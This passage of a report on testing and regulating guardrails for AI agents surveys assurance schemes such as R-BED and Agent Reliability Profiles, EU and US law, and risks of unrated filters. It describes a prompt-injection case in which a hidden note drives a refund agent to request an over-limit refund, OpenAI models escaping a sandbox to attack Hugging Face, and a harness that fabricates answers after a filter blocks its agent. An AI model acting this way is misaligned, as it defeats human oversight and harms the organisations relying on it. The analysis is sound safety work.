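The other two leading American developers also rely on judgement. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025, an internal advisory group reviews the evidence on whether safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk of severe harm and makes a recommendation, and the company's leadership decides. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025 calls for a safety case when a model reaches a critical level of capability, and an internal body decides whether the case is adequate. Both frameworks assess the safeguards together, by the risk that remains after all of them have acted, and neither sets a maximum failure rate for any individual safeguard.

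OpenAI also halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 after its researchers raised safety concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. The company described the decision as a balance between the model's capability and its unauthorised behaviour.

The invoice company can learn from how these developers test guardrails against attacks, but it can't rely on their verdicts for its own guardrails, because a weapons filter that satisfies Anthropic's chief executive may do nothing to stop a forged invoice.

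### R-BED's four levels for a control

*R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026) proposes a method for deciding whether an organisation may deploy a particular AI system with its tools, permissions and controls. One independent researcher developed the method, and nobody has tested whether it leads to better decisions. Its most useful part for guardrails is a ladder of four levels, which the right-hand column applies to the invoice company's payee check.

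| Level | Requirement | Example for the payee check |
|---|---|---|
| L0, present | The control exists and someone has recorded it | The company lists the check among its protections |
| L1, designed | A review finds that the control works outside the model's judgement, that the model controls no path around it, and that it fails safe | The agent cannot read the bank's access key, and payments stop if the check crashes |
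| L2, observed | Its measured effectiveness meets a threshold that someone fixed in advance, even at the pessimistic end of the margin of error | The check stops 1,092 of 1,092 staged payments to unlisted accounts |
| L3, verified | An independent party has verified this evidence | An audit team with its own reporting line, or an outside firm, confirms the result |

Each level also requires meeting all the levels below it. If the agent can reach the bank by another route, the payee check stays at L0 however well it performs in tests. A check that misses its threshold stays at L1, and a control tested by its own team can reach L2 at most.

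R-BED likewise allows a safety case to count only controls backed by evidence. It is stricter when the possible harm is *high-consequence*, meaning severe or irreversible. A control that the organisation counts as protection against such harm must reach L2, and Srivastava expects L3.

Under R-BED, the company classifies a consequence by what could happen without the control. Otherwise its reasoning could become circular. It might say that the payee check makes a large theft very unlikely, classify the theft as minor, and conclude that it doesn't need to test the check. A €250,000 payment that the bank cannot recall is high-consequence, so the payee check needs at least L2. The rule is blunt, because its wording also makes an irrecoverable €40 payment high-consequence.

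Human review gets credit only based on the results of a test with planted errors at a realistic workload. The claim of oversight fails outright if the reviewer cannot block or reverse the action. For high-consequence harm, this evidence must come from outside the team that runs the system. The invoice company's plan to put fake invoices in the clerk's queue would meet these rules if someone outside the payments team ran it.

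#### The refund agent

Srivastava illustrates the method with a customer service agent that answers questions and issues refunds. The agent and all its test results are invented. An attacker hides an instruction in a note that the agent retrieves, and the agent requests a refund above its limit. Its reply to the customer may look normal, so a test that scores only replies would miss the improper request.

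Before testing, the imaginary company decides that a control may fail in at most 10% of forced attempts. This is a loose threshold for a small pilot in which people still approve refunds.

| Claim | Test | Result | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| A hidden note cannot override the refund policy | 20 notes with instructions | 3 led to a request above the limit | Refuted |
| A check on the server rejects refunds above the limit | 25 forced attempts, run by the company's own team | None succeeded, but the true rate could be 13.7% | Unresolved |
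| The same claim, after the company adds an independent authorisation service | 60 forced attempts, run by an independent reviewer | None succeeded, and the true rate is at most 6.0% | Supported |
| The agent does not reveal one customer's data to another | 60 forced attempts, run by an independent reviewer | None succeeded, and the true rate is at most 6.0% | Supported |
| No unauthorised refund ever goes through | None under realistic conditions | No data | Unresolved |

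After the repair, hidden notes can still make the agent request excessive refunds, but the new authorisation service blocks those refunds. The company cannot deploy the agent fully because the last claim, an absolute prohibition, is unresolved. It may run a 30-day pilot on 5% of customer requests. The 5% limit only reduces the number of customers the agent can affect. The case for safety depends on the authorisation service and a second control that restricts which accounts the agent can look up.

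A company has to choose its statistical method in advance, along with the threshold, because the method can decide whether a control near the threshold passes. Srivastava gives 29 clean trials as enough to show a failure rate below 10%, which is correct for a one-sided 95% bound. But the refund example uses a two-sided interval, which would require 36. A control with 30 clean trials would therefore pass under the one-sided bound but fail under the two-sided interval.

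The absolute prohibition is also a problem, because no amount of operation without an unauthorised refund can show that one will never go through. The company would have to either prove the claim, as far as the relevant code allows, or replace "never" with a rate it can tolerate and test.

#### How changes affect the evidence

In R-BED, each piece of evidence has a review date and a list of the components it depends on, such as the model, the prompt and the permissions. The effect of a change depends on its size and on how important the component is to that evidence. For a critical component, a small patch triggers a review, a minor update triggers a new test, and a major change invalidates the evidence. Even a major change to a peripheral component triggers only a review.

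In the refund example, a major model update invalidates the evidence that the server rejects excessive refunds. This is an odd choice, since the claim is that the server rejects them whatever the model writes. Srivastava describes these dependencies as illustrative. The invoice company could reasonably treat the model as peripheral to its payee check, and the check's code, the approved list and the route to the bank as critical. It could then change models without repeating every test of the check. The injection filter's evidence would depend far more on the model behind the filter.

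Many small patches can still add up to a major change without triggering a new test, and Srivastava leaves each organisation to set its own limit. A company can also follow every rule and still deploy an unsafe agent if its tests were poor.

### Agent Reliability Profiles

Banks and their regulators lack a common way to describe what an agent may do and what contains it. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) proposes a standard document for each deployed agent. The paper is a working draft from a project at MLCommons, a non-profit known for AI benchmarks. Hsu is a former acting head of the US Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks.

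A Profile claims only that the agent works reliably with a stated degree of autonomy, in a stated setting, with stated kinds of action, and under stated controls. Hsu and colleagues list 55 named controls, including spending caps, approval gates, and network restrictions. For each control, the Profile records whether it is present, how the company has configured it, and how it has been validated.

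There are three levels of assurance:

- **Level 1, asserted:** software compiles the Profile from the company's documents and settings, and a named owner signs it. Nobody runs the agent.
- **Level 2, validated:** the company tests the agent in its own environment.
- **Level 3, verified:** a qualified independent assessor runs the tests.

Documents alone can therefore support only Level 1. Even this level can reveal a problem, such as credentials that let the agent make changes when the company's policy gives it read-only access.

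Each of the four parts of the claim gets its own level, and the lowest becomes the level of the whole Profile. If an outside firm tests the invoice agent's controls, but the company's only evidence of how much autonomy the agent has is a written policy, the Profile is at Level 1. The rule stops a company from advertising its best result as if it applied to everything. But the controls also receive a single level as a group, so a reader who wants to know about the payee check has to look up its individual entry.

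Hsu and colleagues judge an agent's autonomy by what people do rather than by the software settings. An agent belongs in tier T2 if a person approves every material action. If the logs show that the person approves by reflex, the agent moves to T3, where it handles the whole task and asks for help only when needed. Approvals that each come after half a second would be strong evidence of reflex, but a high approval rate alone would be inconclusive. Hsu and colleagues also suggest planting incorrect proposals to see whether reviewers catch them.

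Unlike a SIL, the levels in R-BED and the Profiles grade the evidence about a control. A filter that stops half of all attacks could reach the top level in either scheme if the threshold was half and an independent assessor had shown that the filter met it. The level is therefore meaningful only alongside an integrity target.

A company can also seek certification under AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents that the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company launched in 2025. It combines an audit of the company's controls with tests of its agent. A certificate may reassure the invoice company's suppliers, but the company would still need a separate result for each guardrail it credits.

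### Failures that good scores cannot offset

Misra, Vyas and colleagues (2026), in *ADMITBench*, evaluate the advice that language models give to operators of industrial plants. They grade each proposed action, not the guardrails around the model, but their scoring rule is relevant to both. An action has to pass five gates, which cover:

1. whether the record of the proposal is complete and valid;
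2. whether the evidence for it is sound;
3. whether the model has understood the hazard;
4. whether the model's authority and the plant's procedures allow the action;
5. whether its physical consequences would be acceptable.

An action that fails any gate gets no overall score. Usefulness affects only the ranking of actions that pass all five. For example, a model might correctly diagnose a cooling fault in a reactor and then recommend a step that relies on a suspect flow measurement. A scoring system that averaged the two could rate this advice highly, but it is ineligible under ADMITBench.

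A company that averaged its guardrails' scores would make a similar mistake. A high score for the payee check could offset a low score for a broken stop switch, but the payee check could not stop a fault that sends hundreds of payments to approved suppliers.

The rule should not extend to layers that guard against the *same* event. As in layer of protection analysis, a stricter payee check can make up for a weaker clerk if it stops the payments the clerk would miss. The gate then applies to the combined miss rate for that event.

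ADMITBench so far covers only a chemical reactor and a distillation column. Misra and colleagues say a pass does not certify a model or authorise anyone to deploy it.

### Triggers, evidence and expiry

| Scheme | What leads to stricter requirements | What counts as evidence | When the result lapses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's policy | The model reaches a capability or usage threshold | Attack tests, monitoring and an overall argument | No fixed expiry, but a new risk report every three to six months |
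| R-BED | The possible harm is severe or irreversible | Results that meet a threshold fixed in advance, with independent verification for the top level | At its expiry date, or after a large enough change to a component it depends on |
| Agent Reliability Profiles | The company, a standards body or a regulator asks for a higher level | Documents, then the company's own tests, then independent tests | At the end of a stated period, or after a change on a stated list |
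| ADMITBench | The plant's profile or the model's authority is more restrictive | Rule checks and simulated consequences | The verdict covers only one action under one version of the plant's profile |

The triggers would lead the invoice company to test at different times. If it switched to a much more capable model but kept the €20,000 limit, a capability threshold might call for stronger protection even though the largest possible payment had not changed. If it kept the model and raised the limit to €250,000, the capability threshold would not prompt a new test. For an agent with one well-defined job, R-BED's consequence-based trigger is better. Capability still matters, because a stronger model may find ways around a guardrail that an older one never tried.

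R-BED has the strictest sample-size requirements. A company also sets minimum results for a Profile before testing, and it can't issue the Profile if any of them is missed. But if a minimum is only "no critical failures", ten clean runs might satisfy it, whereas R-BED's pessimistic bound would leave the same result unresolved against a 10% threshold.

The rules on expiry matter most when a supplier updates a model without asking. A Profile ordinarily becomes void after a model change that *can* alter tested behaviour, so someone has to decide whether a particular update could do that. R-BED's list of dependencies settles much of this beforehand, but only if the company has listed them correctly and the supplier discloses the update.

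## What laws and official guidance require

Neither the European Union's AI Act nor the main American AI laws set a maximum failure rate for an individual guardrail. The AI Act comes closest because it will require providers of some AI systems to choose thresholds in advance and test against them. Official guidance on agents mostly lists controls a company should have, such as a sandbox or a way to stop the agent, without stating how well they must work.

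| Instrument | When it applies | What it means for guardrails |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, rules for high-risk systems | From December 2027 or August 2028 | The provider sets thresholds for the system and tests against them |
| AI Act, ban on AI that makes certain sexual images | Since 2 December 2026 | Safeguards must "reliably prevent" the images, but there is no figure |
| EU Machinery Regulation | From January 2027 | An outside body assesses some safety components that use machine learning |
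| State laws in California, New York and Illinois | California since January 2026, the others from January 2027 | Large developers publish their own safety frameworks |
| US guidance for banks on model risk | Since April 2026 | Nothing for generative or agentic AI, which is out of scope |
| Guidance on agents from six cyber agencies, the UK and Singapore | Published in 2026, voluntary | Organisations adopt the recommended controls |

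### Whether a guardrail can be a high-risk AI system

The AI Act reserves most of its safety requirements for "high-risk" systems. A system can be high-risk because of its use, for example in recruitment, credit scoring or critical infrastructure. It can also be high-risk because it is a regulated product, such as a medical device, or a safety component of one, but only if EU product law requires an outside body to assess the product.

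The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, revised the definition of a safety component in July 2026. A part of a product or of an AI system is now a safety component if it meets either of two conditions:

- its intended purpose is to prevent or mitigate risks to the health and safety of people or property;
- its failure or malfunction endangers the health and safety of people or property.

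The provider, usually the company that develops the system, defines the system's intended purpose in its instructions, sales material and technical documents. The provider also decides whether its own system is high-risk, under the supervision of a national authority.

Suppose a language-model agent manages a hospital's lifts, and a second model monitors the cameras and blocks any command that could hurt a passenger, such as closing the doors on a slow patient. The second model is a learned guardrail meant to prevent injury, so it is a safety component. If the lift requires outside assessment, the guardrail is itself a high-risk AI system. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) give similar examples, including a vision system that stops a robot when a person comes near and AI that supervises another safety system.

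A symbolic guardrail with the same purpose would probably not be high-risk, because the Act covers only systems that infer how to produce their outputs. Ordinary code that keeps the doors open for a fixed minimum time does not involve such inference. Safety rules for lifts would still apply to it.

#### Best-effort guardrails under the Act

The AI Act's first condition is broader than IEC 61508's concept of a safety-related system, because a guardrail only has to be *meant* to reduce a risk to people. A manufacturer that adds a learned filter to the lift as a precaution could therefore have a second high-risk system, even if its safety case holds without the filter. This might discourage some manufacturers from adding one. Calling the filter "quality control" would not necessarily avoid the high-risk classification, because the second condition depends on what happens when the filter fails.

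The European Commission's draft examples for infrastructure are closer to the distinction between credited and best-effort guardrails. Its *Critical Infrastructure* page excludes a tool that predicts road maintenance needs, because the tool is one precaution among several and not essential for safe operation. But the page includes a system that detects heavy objects on weak bridges, even though it describes the system as an additional component not needed to manage the bridge.

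ai-act-law.eu's *Recital 55 Classification of high-risk AI systems in critical infrastructure* helps to explain the difference. According to the recital, safety components protect infrastructure directly but are "not necessary in order for the system to function". A bridge can carry traffic without the detector, but it may not be safe. The road is still safe without the maintenance tool, because other measures protect it. The useful question is therefore whether the infrastructure would be *safe* without the component, which is the same test that identifies a credited guardrail. The draft does not state this test clearly. According to EU AI Regulation Decoded's *Draft High-Risk Guidelines*, the Commission planned to adopt the final version by the end of 2026.

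Whether a security filter counts as a safety component can depend on where it is used. For a regulated product, the draft guidelines treat a cybersecurity component as a safety component if its failure could endanger people. For critical infrastructure, the Act excludes components that serve only cybersecurity. The same injection filter could therefore be a safety component on the hospital's lift agent but not on an agent that helps run an electricity grid, even though a successful attack there could hurt far more people.

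#### The invoice agent

The invoice agent is not part of a regulated product, and paying suppliers is not one of the listed high-risk uses. The draft guidelines also exclude "purely financial loss" from endangerment and give billing controls as an example of a non-safety function. The high-risk rules therefore set no requirements for the agent's guardrails, even if the agent can lose €250,000 in one payment. A similar agent built by the company to screen job applicants would normally be high-risk, and the rules would apply to the whole agent, including its guardrails.

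### What the Act requires of high-risk systems

#### Thresholds that the provider chooses

Article 9 of the AI Act requires the provider to reduce risks until the remaining risk from each hazard, and from the system overall, "is judged to be acceptable". The provider must also test the system against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit its intended purpose.

This resembles the procedure for setting an integrity target, since the provider considers each hazard and sets a probability before testing. But the Article specifies no maximum probability or minimum number of trials. A provider could choose a failure rate of 1 in 10 and present ten trials without a failure as a pass, although it would take 29 to show with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than that.

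The thresholds also apply to the high-risk *system*, so if that system is the job-screening agent, the provider could set thresholds for the whole agent and none for its injection filter. In practice, it would be hard to justify calling the remaining risk acceptable without knowing how much risk the filter removes. If the high-risk system is itself a guardrail, like the model that protects lift passengers, the thresholds apply directly to it, and the Act does require the provider to set something close to an integrity target for a single guardrail.

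Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy and robustness, and the provider must declare the accuracy level and its metrics in the instructions. Buyers can use these figures to compare products, but a system can have high overall accuracy even if one of its guardrails is useless. A miss rate against stated kinds of attack would be much more informative, and the Article does not prevent a provider from choosing that metric. The Article mentions backup and fail-safe plans only as possible ways to achieve robustness.

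#### Human oversight and stop buttons

Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. These people must be able to understand a system's limits, override its output and stop it in a safe state, for example with a stop button. The provider must also enable them to remain aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output.

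The Article does not specify how many errors the reviewers must catch or how quickly a stop must work. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the awareness requirement is hard to enforce, and that the Act's focus on providers neglects design and context as causes of the bias. In Anthropic's study of permission requests, testers refused fewer dangerous commands later in a session. This suggests that context matters a great deal, and a training course on automation bias would not reduce the number of requests.

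Article 14 sets one fixed minimum for a particular guardrail. When a remote biometric system identifies someone, for example by face recognition, the organisation may not act on the result until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. EU or national law can waive this rule for policing, migration, border control and asylum if applying it would be disproportionate.

An inspector can easily check whether two people signed, but not whether two people are enough. If each missed errors as often as Anthropic's paid testers missed dangerous commands, even two fully independent reviewers would both miss about 75% of them. People may be much better at checking faces, which is a different task, but the rule does not require anyone to test whether they are.

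### A ban that already depends on guardrails

Since 2 December 2026, the Act has banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban covers systems built for that purpose. It also covers general systems if such output is foreseeable and reproducible and the provider lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards to "reliably prevent" it.

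The amended Act's most direct treatment of runtime guardrails is in the introductory text to the European Union's amending regulation, which lists "runtime prompt guardrails" and content filters as possible safeguards. Safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the output they target or sufficiently reduce its likelihood, taking foreseeable misuse into account. The provider must also correct any observed or reported misuse.

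"Demonstrably" implies that the provider needs evidence, so having a filter is not enough. But the regulation does not define "sufficiently", and a provider can combine several safeguards without rating any of them. The state-of-the-art standard also changes with the filters available, so it may be strict when good ones exist but permissive when every provider's filters are weak. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) gives the maximum fine for prohibited practices as €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

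### Standards and dates

The Act leaves much of the technical detail to *harmonised standards*. If a provider follows one, authorities presume that it meets the corresponding legal requirement. A standard could therefore define words such as "appropriate" numerically without any change to the Act.

The Commission announced the first harmonised standard for the Act, EN 18286:2026, on 19 October 2026, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada*. Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026) says the standard covers quality management under Article 17. Providers can use it to show that they have sound procedures for developing and checking their systems, but not that a particular filter meets Article 9 or 15.

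Legislators postponed the high-risk rules partly because the preparation of standards was delayed. The rules now apply from 2 December 2027 to the listed uses and from 2 August 2028 to regulated products and their safety components. Legal 500 notes that these dates are fixed even if the remaining standards are late. In that case, providers would have to interpret "appropriate" themselves.

A system already on the market before the relevant date generally stays exempt from the new rules until its design changes significantly. Learned guardrails need frequent updates, but a provider might postpone a major improvement to an exempt filter because it would bring the filter under those rules.

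Where the Act requires an outside assessment, the assessor must be competent in the technology. The amended Act lists codes for the kinds of AI assessors may handle and puts agentic AI under "other emerging AI technologies". An assessor with experience of image classifiers will not automatically qualify to assess an agent.

### Machinery that learns

The EU's Machinery Regulation, which covers industrial robots and other machines, applies from January 2027. Manufacturers can assess most machinery themselves, but six categories require assessment by an outside body. One category is safety components "with fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches", according to the European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products*. A related category, quoted by the law firm Baker McKenzie, covers machines that contain such a system when it has not been sold separately.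 The outside body then assesses only that system.

The meaning of "self-evolving" is unclear. Suppose a factory robot takes commands from a language model, and a trained classifier blocks commands that could injure someone. The manufacturer freezes the classifier after training. On a narrow reading, the classifier is not self-evolving because it no longer learns. Intertek (2025) favours a broad reading, under which the classifier is self-evolving because its behaviour evolved during training. Under that reading, most safety components based on machine learning would need outside assessment.

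Intertek sells certification services, so the broad reading suits its business, but there is a good argument for that reading. ISO/IEC TR 5469 does not allow AI in or near a safety function to keep learning in use, so manufacturers who followed that report would never build a component that fits the narrow reading. It would be odd for legislators to create a category that includes no careful manufacturer's products. But "self-evolving" is a strange way to describe a frozen model, and legislators could have written "trained". Until an authority or court settles the question, planning for outside assessment is the lower-risk choice for a manufacturer.

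The category determines who checks the component but sets no limit on how often it may fail. An outside assessor can still improve the evidence by questioning a convenient test set or pointing out a missing hazard. The Regulation also gives manufacturers a reason to prefer symbolic guardrails, because a speed limit in ordinary code falls into neither machine-learning category.

Under the amended AI Act, a learned safety component in a machine can still be high-risk, but most of the Act's requirements no longer apply to it directly. The Commission must instead add corresponding requirements to the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. Manufacturers will therefore have to follow the Machinery Regulation's assessment rules for about eighteen months before the new AI requirements, including any equivalent of Article 9's thresholds, become binding.

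### American laws and federal guidance

The main American state laws on frontier AI regulate the developers of the most capable models. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework for catastrophic risks, such as an incident that kills more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. The framework must describe how the developer decides that a model is dangerous, what protections it then applies, and how it judges whether they are adequate. New York's RAISE Act also requires developers to publish frameworks and to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours.

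These laws make a developer's promises public and harder to ignore, but the developer still writes them and need not state a failure rate for any safeguard. Illinois's SB 315 goes further by requiring annual independent audits of large developers from 2028. An auditor can find that a developer has not tested a filter it promised to test, but if the developer's framework sets no acceptable miss rate, the auditor has no figure to compare the test results with.

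The state laws do not apply to the invoice company, which only uses a model. Bank regulators have long had guidance on *model risk*, the risk of loss from faulty models. Srivastava describes how this guidance calls for validation before use, continued monitoring and documented decisions about changes. New guidance replaced SR 11-7 in April 2026, and a footnote excludes generative and agentic AI, so it would not cover a similar agent at a bank.

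Under the footnote's exclusion, a small conventional classifier that scores invoices for fraud might still fall under the guidance, while a language model that checks the same invoices would not, even though it is harder to validate. A bank can still apply the same principles voluntarily, and it remains responsible for its losses despite the exclusion.

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) cannot impose targets on companies. Its AI Risk Management Framework sets out voluntary outcomes, including monitoring after deployment, and leaves organisations to choose the tests and thresholds. In February 2026, NIST began an initiative to develop standards for AI agents, emphasising security and agents' identities. Such standards could eventually give companies common ways to test a permission check, even if each company still chose its own target.

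### Official guidance on agents

In May 2026, six cybersecurity agencies from the United States, Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom published "Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services" (CISA, 2026). According to A&O Shearman's *CISA and ASD's ACSC publish joint guidance on securing agentic AI systems*, the guidance recommends building in security controls from the start and beginning with lower-risk tasks.

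The agencies advise organisations to assume that agents may behave unexpectedly. Until evaluation methods and standards mature, they recommend "prioritizing resilience, reversibility and risk containment over efficiency gains", as quoted in Autokaam's *Five Eyes Guts Agentic Rollouts, Bleeds the Productivity Pitch*. This is sensible when nobody has reliable failure rates. The invoice company could follow the advice by keeping the €20,000 limit and holding each payment for an hour, without first measuring how often its injection filter fails. But the advice doesn't establish whether €20,000 is low enough.

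The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published interim advice in August 2026 that comes closer to a method for choosing guardrails. According to Professional Security, an organisation should first decide how much autonomy to give the agent and how much risk to accept, then examine the safeguards already in the model. It should add more if the consequences of failure exceed its risk tolerance. The NCSC also recommends always running agents in a robust sandbox and being able to "pull the plug" immediately.

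The advice rightly puts risk tolerance before the choice of safeguards, but it leaves out the step of showing that the extra safeguards bring the risk back within tolerance. A company could follow the advice by adding a second injection filter that misses the same emails as the first.

Singapore's January 2026 *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* is also voluntary. It recommends limiting an agent's access and autonomy in advance, deciding which actions need human approval, and auditing whether human oversight remains effective. The audit recommendation is particularly useful because it concerns how well one guardrail works, not only whether it exists. The company would still have to decide what share of planted errors its clerk must catch.

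### Whether the law should fix minimum levels

A single legal limit on how often guardrails can fail would suit few agents, because the possible harm and the number of attempts vary widely. Suppose a law allowed a company's guardrails to miss no more than 1 fraudulent payment in 10. A company that just met this limit would lose about €104,000 a year if it faced 52 attempts at €20,000 each, and about €9.1 million if it faced 365 attempts at €250,000 each. The limit would be far too weak for the company losing €9.1 million, and perhaps needlessly strict for an agent that can spend only €50.

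A regulator could avoid this problem by setting the tolerable level of harm, as in American aviation, and leaving companies to calculate the miss rate. This approach suits harms such as deaths, which can be compared across products and fall on people who did not choose the risk. It is less suited to the invoice company, because most of the money at stake is the company's own.

The difficulty of measuring miss rates is a second reason for leaving targets to developers. A guardrail's miss rate depends heavily on the test, so a legal maximum of 10% would mean little unless the law also specified the test. Developers could then tune their guardrails to that test. Independent testers with private test cases can reduce this problem. The non-profit CREST has begun to accredit companies that test AI systems, which may help buyers find competent testers, but it does not accredit the guardrails themselves.

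*Acceptable Risks in Europe's Proposed AI Act* criticises the original proposal for requiring that any remaining risk be "acceptable", and questions whether that requirement is workable. It favours considering reasonableness, costs and benefits, with more guidance from regulators. The final Article 9 moves partly in this direction, because it covers only risks that a provider can reasonably reduce through design, development or technical information. But someone still has to decide how much the provider must reduce those risks.

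Under Article 9, the provider sets the threshold, usually runs the test and judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The case for fixed minimums starts with the provider's freedom to set the threshold. A provider whose filter misses 17% of attacks can set a limit of 20% and pass. If the provider has to fix the limit before the test, it can't move it afterwards, but it can still choose a lenient one. An authority can challenge that limit, but it may struggle to show that 20% is too high without a common reference to compare it with.

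Fixed levels would also make the law more predictable, which matters because a manager who could face prosecution needs to know what counts as an adequate safeguard. Mondaq's *Two-Minute Recap IT Law Matters Around The Globe* reports that an Italian decree in force since 30 September 2026 introduces criminal penalties for failing to adopt required technical safeguards or human oversight for high-risk AI.

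Harmonised standards seem a suitable place for such levels, because standards bodies can revise them more easily than legislators can amend a law. But technical committees would then decide how much risk the public should bear. In *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), the European Ombudsman, the EU's complaints watchdog, called for more openness in how the standards bodies work. Openness would matter even more if the standards contained numerical limits.

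For most agents, a legal minimum standard of evidence would be more useful than a fixed miss rate. If a company relies on a guardrail to protect other people, the law could require the company to state in advance a target and the conditions under which it applies, run enough trials to support that target, and repeat the trials after any relevant change. The invoice company could still choose its own target for losses that only it would bear, and its suppliers could see what it had promised about the safety of their payments. Regulators could then reserve numerical limits on harm for agents that can kill or seriously injure people.

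## What can go wrong when guardrails are left unrated

A company that has rated its payee check may still add an injection filter, a second judge or a monitor without rating any of them. The usual justification is that an extra guardrail can only help. If it works, it stops some harm, and if it doesn't, the company is no worse off than before. This argument has three premises:

- The extra guardrail causes no harm itself.
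- Nobody relaxes another measure because of it.
- The rated measures remain as reliable as before.

Security experts had a similar dispute before AI agents existed. Scott Sagan argued in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that adding guards at American nuclear plants might make the plants less secure, because all the guards may share a weakness, each may leave the work to the others, and managers who feel protected may take more risks. Ghaffarzadegan simulated these effects in *How a System Backfires* and found support for two of the three. Bunn replied to Sagan in *Thinking about how many guards will do the job*. He cites interviews as some evidence that such side effects occurred at American plants after 2001, but adds that they don't rule out a substantial benefit from more guards. Side effects don't rule out a substantial benefit from more guardrails either, so the argument's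 premises need testing case by case.

### When the guardrail does the harm

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) examines failed runs of multi-agent systems, including 58 runs of Magentic-One, in which a controlling agent directs four others that browse the web, read files, write code and use a terminal. In 26 of the 58 runs (45%), the model provider's content filter rejected a request from the controlling agent and ended that agent's work. In 25 of those 26, the harness then issued a final answer that no agent had produced.

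Something similar could happen to the invoice agent. Suppose the agent uses its model to check whether an invoice for pesticides matches the purchase order, and the provider's filter blocks the request because it mentions poison. The harness receives an error message instead of an answer. If a programmer wrote the harness to finish every invoice, it might default to "matched" and send the payment. Without the filter, the agent would at least have compared the two documents.

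The 45% figure comes from a text search of all 184 raw records, so it doesn't depend on anyone's judgement. The other 126 runs came from a different system and contained no such crash. The rest of the study is less certain, because it relies on a language model to read 95 failed runs and identify where each went wrong, and the researchers have not yet compared the model's judgements with human ones.

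The search result is also limited because the collection contains only failures, so it can't show how often the filter disrupts runs in general. Many of the 26 runs might have failed anyway, since an earlier mistake had almost always occurred in the runs the researchers analysed in detail. The tasks were also questions in a closed environment, with no money at stake. But the study shows that a filter and a carelessly built harness can together produce a false result, and that people can miss it. For 21 of the 25 invented answers, the people who labelled the collection blamed an agent other than the controlling one, usually the web browser.

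A guardrail more often does harm by blocking legitimate work. *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (2026) tested guardrails on agents that control a robot or simulated body. Without a guardrail, one agent completed 61.9% of safe tasks. The least intrusive guardrail lowered this to 59.2%. Another, which checked the agent's written plans, lowered it to 45.2% and raised false alarms 26.8% of the time. Adding camera images cut that guardrail's false alarms to 18.1%, but the paper suggests the images also made attacks harder to detect.

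### Hidden reliance

People can relax other measures because an unrated guardrail has a good record. Suppose the company's injection filter blocks 95% of fraudulent emails, but the company has set no target for the filter and doesn't rely on it. After six months without an incident, the purchasing staff complain that adding a new supplier to the approved list takes days, so the company lets the agent add an account by itself if the account number arrives in an email that the filter has passed.

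A fraudulent email that gets past the filter can now put the fraudster's account on the list, and the payee check will allow the payment. With 52 attempts a year at €20,000 each, the expected loss is:

52 × 0.05 × €20,000 = €52,000

This is more than twice the €25,000 that the company tolerates. If an update to the filter's model lowers the catch rate to 80%, the expected loss rises to €208,000. The company's records still describe the filter as best-effort, because nobody decided to rely on it when the company chose to speed up a slow procedure.

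Relaxing one guardrail because another works isn't always a mistake, but doing so without noticing is dangerous. When Anthropic let a classifier replace most permission requests in Claude Code, it did so openly and measured how well both the classifier and human testers caught dangerous commands.

Unrated protections can also prevent more harm than anyone realises until they are missing. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped a sandbox during a cybersecurity evaluation and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The evaluation ran the models without the harness and system prompt used in OpenAI's products. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that adding them can reduce the models' tendency to attack infrastructure more than 100-fold. Someone who had seen the models only in a product could easily have attributed their good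 behaviour to the models themselves.

### How a filter hides a broken check

A filter can also hide the failure of a rated guardrail behind it. Suppose fraudsters attempt a fraudulent payment once a week, the payee check breaks down about a year after each repair, and the company discovers a breakdown only when a fraudulent payment goes through.

Without the filter, the first loss comes about one week after a breakdown, so the company loses a payment every 53 weeks. With a filter that blocks 95% of attempts, the first loss comes about 20 weeks after a breakdown, so the company loses a payment every 72 weeks. The filter reduces losses by only about a quarter because it mostly postpones the loss that would reveal the fault.

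The filter still helps a little in this example. It becomes harmful if the company treats the quiet months as evidence that the payee check works and tests the check less often. The company can solve this by sending hourly test payments to the check without passing them through the filter. Breakdowns are then short, and the filter reduces the few remaining losses by its full factor of 20.

Blocked attempts also provide useful information about an agent. In *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (2026), an older model, Llama 3.1, attempted violations at a rate of 82% in one kind of test condition but completed them at a rate of only 41%, because controls around the model blocked the rest. A developer who counted only completed violations would think the model half as dangerous as it was. If the developer then let the model act without those controls, completed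 violations could double.

#### False alarms and shared switches

People often switch off a guardrail that interrupts them too much. Koch warns that runtime safety which destroys usability "will be bypassed in practice", and many Claude Code users already bypass permission requests.

Switching off an unrated filter does more harm when the same setting also controls other guardrails, as it may in a harness that runs all its checks from one module. If the injection filter holds up twenty legitimate invoices on the last day of the month, a hurried administrator may disable the whole module, including the payee check. The payee check then gives no protection, even if its code has been proved correct. The company can prevent this by giving each guardrail its own switch and requiring a second person's approval to turn off a credited one.

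### No owner, no test and no alarm

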